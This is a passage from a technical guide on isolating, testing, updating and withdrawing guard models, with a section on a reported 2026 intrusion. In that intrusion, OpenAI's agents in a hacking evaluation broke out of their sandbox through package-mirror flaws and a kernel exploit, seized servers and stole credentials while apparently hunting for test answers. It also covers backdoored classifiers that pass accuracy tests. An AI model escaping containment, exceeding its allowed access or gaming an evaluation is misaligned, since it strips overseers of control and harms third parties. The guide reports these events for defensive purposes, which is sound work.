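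| Container with a restricted kernel interface | A program that handles most requests to the kernel itself | That program and the kernel functions it relies on | Slower file and network operations, and some software won't run | Requests still reach the host's driver |
| Small virtual machine | A kernel of its own | The software that runs the virtual machine | More memory, a slower start and more to maintain | Often ties up a whole card |

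The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices for every program on the machine.

Even running the guard in a separate process is a big improvement over loading it inside the application. The process needs its own user account, though, because on Linux one process can often read the environment variables of another under the same account. Separate processes can also have their own packages, so Qwen3Guard-Stream and NVIDIA's detector can run on the same machine despite needing different versions of transformers.

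A container's default settings don't fully isolate a guard. Docker normally lets a container connect to the internet and runs its software as the administrator inside the container. A deployer has to change both settings, make the guard's files read-only and avoid giving the container access to the host's folders.

Even a well-configured container shares the host's kernel. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, argues that people should stop running untrusted software on a shared kernel, since one kernel flaw can be enough for a breakout. It also warns that user namespaces, a common remedy, may increase the risk. They make the container's administrator an ordinary user on the host, but they also let code in the container use parts of the kernel that an ordinary user couldn't otherwise reach.

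gVisor, an open-source project from Google, is the best-known way of restricting the kernel interface. It handles most of the container's requests in a program of its own, so a flaw in the kernel is harder to reach. A guard spends most of its time on arithmetic and little on files or connections, so it should lose less speed than, say, a database would. A deployer should still measure this with its own guard.

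A virtual machine isolates the guard further by giving it a separate kernel. Hostile code that takes over that kernel must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host.

Isolating a guard is harder when it uses a GPU. To use one from a container, a deployer has to install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Deployment*. Code in the container can then send requests to the GPU driver, which is large and runs with kernel privileges on the host. gVisor passes these requests on, so it offers less protection against flaws in the driver than against flaws in the rest of the kernel.

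A virtual machine can have its own GPU driver, but the host usually has to give it the whole GPU, which is wasteful for a small guard. The smallest Qwen3Guard model has 0.6 billion parameters, which take up about 1.2 GB at the usual two bytes each, while a data-centre GPU may have 80 GB of memory. Some GPUs can be split into partitions. A deployer with several guards could also run them in one virtual machine, but hostile code in one guard could then interfere with the others.

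If somebody has read the guard's code, a container with read-only files and no network access or credentials is a reasonable minimum. A virtual machine is worth the trouble if nobody has reviewed the code, or if the same host runs systems that hold valuable data. Choosing a virtual machine is much easier when the guard is small and fast enough without a GPU.

### NVIDIA's separate server

NVIDIA recommends running the simpler jailbreak checks in NeMo Guardrails, which use GPT-2, on a separate server. The checks can also run inside the application, but NVIDIA advises against this except for testing and doesn't give a reason. These checks need no repository code, so the advice may have more to do with speed and reliability than with security.

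*Jailbreak Detection Deployment* recommends NVIDIA's ready-made Docker setup for both kinds of check. The setup improves security more for the model-based detector, which probably still runs Snowflake's code.

A deployer can easily run the GPT-2 checks inside the application by accident, because they run there if the configuration doesn't give the address of a separate server. The library rejects an address that doesn't begin with `http://` or `https://`, but it accepts a configuration with no address. A deployer should therefore confirm that the separate server is receiving requests. If that server is on another machine, the connection should use `https://` because it carries customers' text.

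Separate containers also let the deployer limit which code can read credentials. NVIDIA's *Deploy the NeMo Guardrails Library with Docker* describes one image for the library and others for the checking servers, and tells users to secure the credential file on the host. The library needs credentials to call the main model, but the jailbreak detector doesn't need them, so the deployer can give the file only to the library's container.

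Many engineers would expect a separate server to slow the application down. NVIDIA's measurements don't support that:

| Where the check ran | Average time on a CPU | Average time on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| In a local Docker container | 2,057 ms | 115 ms |
| Inside the application | 3,227 ms | 157 ms |

The container was 36% faster on a CPU and 27% faster on a GPU. A container doesn't make arithmetic faster, so the difference probably has another cause. The two setups may have used different library versions, or the application may have competed with the check for processor time. NVIDIA doesn't name the hardware or explain the result.

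NVIDIA also sent only ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens to each setup and published just the averages. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so longer prompts take extra work, and one or two of them could account for much of an average. NVIDIA didn't report how long the slowest requests took or what happens when many arrive at once. The container ran on the same machine, so the figures exclude the delay of a real network. NVIDIA didn't test gVisor or a virtual machine.

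Given these results, a local container is unlikely to add a large delay to a check of this kind. The choice of processor seems to matter far more, since the CPU took about 18 times as long as the GPU in the container. Giving up the GPU to simplify isolation would have added almost two seconds to the average check in NVIDIA's test.

The delay needs to be measured separately for guards that check every token. Suppose each request to the guard's server takes one extra millisecond. A guard that checks a finished answer adds one millisecond in total, but Qwen3Guard-Stream, called once for each token of a 500-token answer, adds half a second. That delay is spread over the time the answer takes to appear, so the customer may not notice it. The application can also reduce the delay by sending tokens in small groups, but it would then stop a bad answer slightly later.

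### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which a malicious dataset led to the theft of credentials, shows what can happen when a program that handles strangers' files has too many permissions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder moved over a weekend from a worker machine that processed uploaded datasets to the underlying server and then to several internal clusters.

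Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent was running on. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and were looking for them.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the fuller report of 27 July, and OpenAI's technical report in August filled in much of what was missing:

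| | Hugging Face's account on 16 July | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | An AI agent running on an unknown model | OpenAI's models, in an internal evaluation |
| Customers' data | Assessment still under way | Five datasets that appear to be connected to the test, and records of search queries |
| Public models | No evidence of tampering | No effect on any beyond those five datasets |
| Source code and releases | Published software verified clean | The intruder changed a private repository, but nobody merged or released the change |

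The finding about customers' data comes from the report's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's published container images and packages also matched their expected hashes. A deployer who downloaded a guard that month therefore has no specific reason to suspect that the intruder altered it.

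Hugging Face is no longer the only source for these conclusions. OpenAI's report agrees that the change to the source code went no further. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, also attributes the attack to OpenAI's agents. But that investigation focused on the agents' behaviour, so the finding that public models were untouched still depends mainly on Hugging Face's own checks.

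OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one server. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters.

According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's system exposed the contents of a worker's environment, including production credentials, about eleven and a half hours before the agents first ran a command there. Blocking repository code would not have prevented this leak, but the leak would have exposed much less if the environment had contained no credentials.

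OpenAI's report also gives an example of narrow permissions working. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained temporary credentials for a worker's server. Those credentials let the agent read information about that server and the worker on it, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents got further because they found credentials with broader access.

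Hugging Face's report, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes the weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human could have exploited: unsafe processing of datasets, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The last three concern what the worker could reach, so removing permissions deserves at least as much effort as choosing a stronger container.

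Hugging Face closed the routes that had let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and, according to noze, blocked every program there from reaching the cloud metadata service. A deployer can block a guard's access to that service from the start.

Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that any system processing outside data needs the same controls as a server that builds and tests software. A guard closely resembles a dataset worker because it reads text from outsiders, and a guard with repository code also runs a program that somebody else wrote.

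### A sandbox with one way out

In the same incident, OpenAI's models were supposed to be isolated. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could reach Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages from the internet and kept copies for internal use. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet.

OpenAI had already taken Artifactory offline on 5 July, after discovering that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. Staff rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. Fixing the known flaws wasn't enough while the agents could still reach the service and it was still connected to the internet.

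Many deployers have an internal package mirror, which protects them from malicious new packages. But the mirror usually has internet access, and a guard that can reach it may be able to get out through it. The download and build jobs need the mirror, but the running guard doesn't. Shared caches, logging systems and storage services may also give the guard a way out. A deployer should list everything the guard can connect to, then what each of those systems can connect to.

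OpenAI calls the incident unprecedented. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, considers it a classic isolation failure, in which every agent could reach one shared component with network access. Both can be right, since the attackers were new, but Horatau's explanation is more useful to a deployer because it identifies something to check. Horatau also points out that designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes assume hostile code will eventually break out, so they add further barriers to contain it.

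The incident gave some evidence that one barrier can slow an attacker after another fails. On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, and it needed the flaws in Artifactory to get past them. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a container and take over the server running it. A deployer that relies on containers therefore has to install kernel updates promptly.

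OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, one in the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If one layer is misconfigured, the other still applies. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the test environment. A deployer can copy the network arrangement with little effort by blocking the guard's connections both in the container's settings and in a firewall outside the host.

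During the attack, the agents gained administrator rights inside a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, through a program the customer had left open to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's own systems were not compromised. But the container allowed outbound connections, so the agents could use it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Isolation that protects only the host can therefore leave other systems exposed.

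Few deployers will find anything as capable as these agents inside a guard. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which achieved nothing. The malicious repositories found on hubs so far have mostly been much simpler, and many depended on the network. The fake Privacy Filter had to download its password stealer, and the fake Llama model had to send out what it stole. Blocking outbound connections would have prevented both the download and the transfer. The first trial of a new guard needs the same protection, since people often try models on laptops with saved passwords.

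### The text and the verdict

Isolation cannot hide the text from the guard, because the guard has to read it. Removing the network connection leaves hostile code no easy way to send that text anywhere, but it cannot seal the guard off completely. The code could still leak small amounts through the guard's verdicts, since an outsider who sends prompts to the chatbot can see which ones it blocks. This would be slow, and none of the known malicious repositories worked this way.

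The deployer can limit the data that hostile code could steal. The application can remove account numbers and customers' names before it sends text to the guard, unless the guard's purpose is to find personal information. A company that serves several clients can run a separate copy of the guard for each, so that hostile code in one copy never receives another client's conversations. Regularly restarting the guard clears whatever it has kept in memory.

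The application should also treat the guard's reply as untrusted input. For Llama Guard, the application can accept only "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes from the published list. Mozilla.ai's library only looks for the word "unsafe", so a nonsense reply would count as a pass. A strict check also keeps a command or link in a malicious guard's reply from reaching another program that might act on it.

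Neither a strict check nor a virtual machine helps if the publisher's code returns a properly formatted but wrong verdict. A second guard that runs no repository code can catch some of these cases. A deployer that needs Qwen3Guard-Stream to interrupt answers could also run Llama Guard on the finished text. Running both takes more computing power and will produce more false alarms, and Llama Guard may flag an answer too late. But the two guards come from different publishers, so someone who had corrupted one would still have to get past the other.

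## Testing, updating and withdrawing a guard

A guard may still give wrong verdicts after a deployer has confirmed its publisher, read its code, matched its hashes and cut it off from the network. Someone may have altered the weights before the publisher released them, or a legitimate update may have changed what the guard blocks. To find out, the deployer has to run the guard on examples with known correct verdicts. The deployer also needs a plan for what to do if a guard turns out to be bad.

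### The deployer's own test

The test is a fixed set of prompts and answers, each labelled with the verdict the deployer wants. The deployer runs it before the guard's first use and after every change, including changes to the chat template, the transformers library or the server software.

A guard's total score can stay the same after an update even when its verdicts change. A guard that gets 270 of 300 items right both before and after an update may have corrected ten old mistakes and made ten new ones, all on the same subject. The deployer should therefore save every verdict and compare the two runs item by item.

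Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for this test. API7's *Qwen3Guard Guardrails*, a guide to running Qwen3Guard-Gen behind the company's AISIX gateway, lists Qwen's F1 scores for the three model sizes on one set of responses. The scores are 83.6, 84.0 and 84.0 out of 100, which are too close to help much in choosing between the models. API7 also recommends testing every language in the deployer's policy, because a guard that supports 119 languages may still be weak in some of them. A private test also offers some protection against tampering, because someone who alters a guard can check that it still does well on a public benchmark but not on items they have never seen.

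Guards that generate their verdict as text can classify the same message differently from one run to the next. API7 prevents most of this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. At a higher temperature, test results would vary even when nobody had changed anything.

The test should go through the whole application, because a sound guard can sit behind a faulty connection. API7 describes three faults that produce no obvious error:

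- Qwen3Guard's chat template ignores everything before the first user or system message. If the gateway sends only the main model's answer, the guard receives an empty conversation and returns "Safe" whatever the answer contains.
- A misspelt function name in the script that calls the guard turns off the check on prompts or the check on answers.
- If the open-source gateway can't compile the script at all, it skips the guard and goes on serving customers.

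A test that sends only harmful prompts would miss the first fault. API7 tests the check on answers by temporarily replacing the main model with a stand-in that always returns text the guard should block. A real model might refuse the request, which would leave the guard nothing to block.

### How many items the test needs

Suppose a change affects a share p of the guard's verdicts. The chance that it does not affect the verdict on a random test item is 1 − p, so the chance that it affects none of n random items is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one item reveals the change is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

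| Share of verdicts affected | 100 items | 300 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

With 300 test items, the deployer has about a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects one verdict in 100, but only about a 26% chance if it affects one in 1,000. Raising that 26% to 95% takes about 3,000 items. In general, the deployer needs roughly 3/p items for a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects a fraction p of verdicts.

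The formula assumes that the items are a random sample of the traffic the change affects, so a random sample of all customer messages can be a bad choice. Suppose one message in 100 is harmful, and an altered guard lets through a tenth of the harmful ones. The change affects only 0.1% of total traffic, so a sample of 300 random messages, about three of them harmful, would probably miss it. A separate set of 300 harmful messages would almost certainly reveal it, because the change affects 10% of those. The deployer should keep separate sets of harmful and harmless items, and make the harmful set large enough to cover each category it cares about.

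Testing a guard on ordinary messages may never reveal a change that affects only a few rare inputs chosen by an attacker. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) includes tampered classifiers that kept about 98% accuracy on ordinary items while failing on chosen ones, and *HAMLOCK* (2025) notes that accuracy on clean test data can't expose such tampering. Adding more ordinary messages doesn't help if none of them contains the chosen input.

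Comparing hashes would reveal such a change, unless somebody made it before the publisher recorded the hashes. In that case, the best available protection is a second guard from another publisher, which is unlikely to fail on the same inputs.

### Updating without losing the old version

An update deserves the same care as a new guard:

1. Compare the new commit with the one in use. Read every changed line in the Python files, the configuration and the chat template, and look for new files and new packages.
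2. Pin the new commit, record its hashes and run the test.
3. Run the old and new versions side by side on real traffic. The old version still decides what to block, and the application only records the new one's verdicts.
4. Move a small part of the traffic to the new version, then the rest. Keep the old version's model files, packages and container image, so that going back takes minutes.

The third step can reveal much smaller changes than the test, because nobody has to label the messages in advance and staff only have to read those on which the two versions disagree. If the update changes one verdict in 10,000, the versions have about a 95% chance of disagreeing at least once over 30,000 messages.

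If the old and new versions of a guard have the same weights, there should be almost no disagreements between them, and each one needs an explanation. A retrained guard will often disagree with its predecessor for ordinary reasons, so a deliberate change could go unnoticed. Sorting the disagreements by subject makes such a change easier to spot. Fifty disagreements scattered over every category look like the result of retraining, but the update should stop if all fifty are about one chemical.

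AISIX has a monitor mode that records what a guard would have blocked but lets it through. API7 suggests putting an existing guard into this mode before changing its policy, but the guard then blocks nothing until someone turns blocking back on. On a live product, it is safer to add the new version as a second guard in monitor mode and leave the old one blocking.

The trial should also measure cost, speed and memory. In July 2026, an update to the LiteLLM gateway broke the reuse of stored prompts for some people running the coding tool Claude Code through Amazon's cloud. The main model's answers stayed correct, but LiteLLM said these users' daily spending doubled or tripled.

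Some faults appear only under conditions that a short trial will never produce. LiteLLM 1.100.0 ran out of memory only when a model provider kept failing while the gateway's Redis database was also unreachable. One process reached 61 GB, and a customer's whole platform went down. LiteLLM had merged a fix two days before it marked that version as stable, but had not included it. The previous version, 1.99.1, was unaffected, so a deployer who had kept it could have switched back immediately.

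### Taking a bad guard out of service

A guard that gives bad verdicts but has run no hostile code is fairly simple to withdraw. The deployer switches to the old version or another guard and deletes the bad one from its internal store. If the deployer signs the guards it approves, the bad one's signature remains valid, so the servers also need a list of hashes to refuse. The deployer should then run the stored messages from the affected period through a sound guard to see what the bad one missed.

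Withdrawing a guard that has run hostile code takes much more work, because removing the guard doesn't recover anything the code has stolen or undo its other changes to the machine. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) warns that going back to a clean package is not a full fix. Advice issued after the other 2026 incidents agrees on the main points, which are to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential the code could have reached, and rebuild the machine instead of cleaning it.

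Rebuilding can still be necessary when investigators have published a list of the malware's files, because the list covers only what they have found, and malware can download more after it starts. According to OSV, the malicious Guardrails AI release tried to stay on the machine. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's advice after the October compromise of LiteLLM, explains that users repairing an installation had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling version 1.106.2, because installing over them was not enough.

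How much the deployer has to replace depends on where the guard ran:

| Where the guard ran | Credentials to revoke | What to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| A container with no credentials or outbound connections | Any that a second check shows it could reach after all | The container, and the host if there are signs of a breakout |
| Inside the gateway | Model providers' keys, database passwords and cloud credentials | The gateway's host |
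| A build machine | Tokens for source code, publishing and deployment | The machine and everything it has built since |
| An employee's laptop | Saved passwords, browser sessions, SSH keys and cloud tokens | The whole laptop |

HiddenLayer told victims of the fake Privacy Filter not to log in to anything from the affected computer before wiping it. It also told them to treat their browser sessions as stolen, because a thief can use a stolen session to get into an account without a password or a second login step.

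The search for credentials should include logs. Until a fix in March 2026, LiteLLM could log API keys in plain text if a deployer's custom guard returned the whole request it had received.

A search for affected machines can miss some of them. LiteLLM published scripts, contributed by its users, that search build records for the malicious March versions. By default the scripts cover 08:00 to 12:44 UTC, but PyPI's figures imply that the packages stayed available until about 13:11. A deployer who ran the scripts unchanged could have missed builds from the last 27 minutes. Datadog advises deployers to separate machines that only had the package from those that probably ran it, and not to treat any machine as safe without proof.

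### Whether to revoke credentials first

*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes an attack on two families of JavaScript packages in August 2026 in which revoking the stolen credentials at once, most people's first instinct, could have made things worse. The malware checked every minute whether the GitHub token it had stolen still worked. If it didn't, the malware ran a command that the attacker could change at any time, so nobody could predict the damage.

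Marinho therefore recommends this order:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it running, because its memory is evidence.
2. Copy the evidence.
3. Remove the malware.
4. Revoke the credentials.
5. Check what the attacker did with them.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a similar plan for the May campaign that also hit Guardrails AI. The company scanned all its computers centrally and intended to isolate any affected ones, copy their disks and only then replace credentials. It found no affected computers, so the later steps were not tested in practice.

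The notice to Guardrails AI users included instructions to replace their credentials, but none to disconnect the machine first. It is unclear whether that release could react to a revoked token, but disconnecting the machine takes little effort and also stops further theft.

Waiting is also risky, because stolen credentials work from anywhere. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports that in LiteLLM's October compromise, the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after uploading the package. Making a full forensic copy of several servers could easily take longer.

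Marinho's own explanation suggests a compromise. A disconnected machine can't detect that a token has stopped working, so the trap can't go off there. Once every affected machine is offline, a deployer can revoke the most dangerous credentials from a clean computer and collect the evidence afterwards. A deployer that isn't sure it has found every affected machine has to weigh possible damage to one it missed against continued use of the stolen credentials. If a key can publish software or control a whole cloud account, revoking it immediately will usually be better.

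Creating a new key isn't enough if the old one still works. LiteLLM removed its exposed master key from public view in May but never revoked it, which made the October attack possible.

### What the product does without its guard

An application gets no usable verdict from its guard when the deployer has withdrawn the guard, the guard's server is down, or the guard's reply makes no sense. The application then has to block everything (fail closed) or let everything through (fail open).

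Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages an hour, ten of them harmful. If it fails closed, it turns away 9,990 harmless messages. If it fails open, the ten harmful ones reach the main model, which might answer about seven of them if it behaved like the unguarded model in the Jev study. A garden centre might reasonably accept seven harmful requests being answered in an hour, but a company whose agent can make payments or change customer records should not.

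Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to overload the guard, because content passes unfiltered when the guard stops responding. Overloading a guard that fails closed only takes the product out of service.

API7 has separate settings for prompts and answers, and both fail closed by default. The application receives different error codes for an unavailable guard and for harmful content, so it can apologise for a fault instead of accusing a customer of breaking the rules. If a deployer chooses to fail open, the gateway marks unchecked messages in its usage records so that someone can count and check them later.

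An unreadable verdict should count as a refusal. When *Qwen3Guard-Stream* returns no usable risk level, Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library fails the text and adds a `parse_failure` marker, so that staff can tell a broken guard from a harmful message. With Llama Guard, the same library passes the text whenever the model's reply lacks the word "unsafe", so a deployer has to check how unreadable verdicts are handled for each guard.

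By default, AISIX waits five seconds for a guard and then treats it as unavailable. If the time limit is too short for long messages when traffic is heavy, a guard that fails closed will block them even though nothing has broken.

Many products have options between the two extremes. The application can switch to a smaller backup guard, answer common questions with prepared text, pass customers to staff, or turn off the agent's tools while leaving ordinary chat available. The deployer has to build and test such a fallback before it needs one.

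None of these settings helps if the gateway skips the guard, as the open-source version of AISIX does when it can't compile the script. AISIX lists the rejected guard in a status report, but messages go through unchecked until someone reads the report and repairs the script. A simple way to detect this is to send a known harmful test message through the product every few minutes and alert someone if it isn't blocked.

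### When PyPI quarantines the whole project

A deployer can be unable to install a clean version of a guard because of a malicious version it never used. When PyPI quarantines a project, nobody can install any of its versions or upload new ones. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that quarantine lets administrators stop malware quickly and reverse the decision if they were wrong. PyPI had one full-time security employee at the time.

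PyPI knew this would disrupt people using earlier, clean versions of a mature project. It considered quarantining single releases, but judged the case rare and put off the extra work. Of about 140 projects quarantined in the first months, only one returned, which suggests that nearly all were worthless. LiteLLM and Guardrails AI were the rare case PyPI had foreseen, mature projects with clean earlier versions.

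In *Deployment Build Error*, wendyrachel (2026) describes following advice in March to pin LiteLLM to the clean version 1.82.6. The build still failed because PyPI offered no versions of the package. FutureSearch reported at 20:15 UTC that PyPI had lifted its quarantine of LiteLLM, so the outage lasted up to about seven hours.

The same thing happened to Guardrails AI in May. Even an early version, 0.1.3, became impossible to install around 12 May, as shown on the *guardrails-ai 0.1.3* page from StableBuild, which sells access to old copies of PyPI. By 5 June, users could upgrade to a clean version, 0.10.2, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026).

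In the meantime, the maintainers told users to install version 0.10.0 from GitHub. This was a reasonable stopgap, but installing from an exact commit that the deployer had recorded before the attack would have been safer. The attack had begun with an employee's stolen GitHub token, and whoever controls a repository can move a version tag to different code. The maintainers also announced that they would cancel every customer's key for the Guardrails Hub on the afternoon of 13 May, less than two days after the malicious release. Deployers who missed the notice could have lost service even if they had never installed that release.

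A guard that is already running keeps running during a quarantine. But if each new server installs its packages from PyPI, servers that restart or are added to handle more traffic will fail to start. The remaining servers slow down, and the application begins to treat the guard as unavailable. A product that fails open then lets messages through unchecked.

The remedy is to build the guard's container image once, store it with the model files, and start every server from that copy. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and published their hashes, so deployers could confirm that a stored copy was clean. A deployer can check that this setup works by blocking PyPI and the model hub on a test system, restarting the guard and running the test set.
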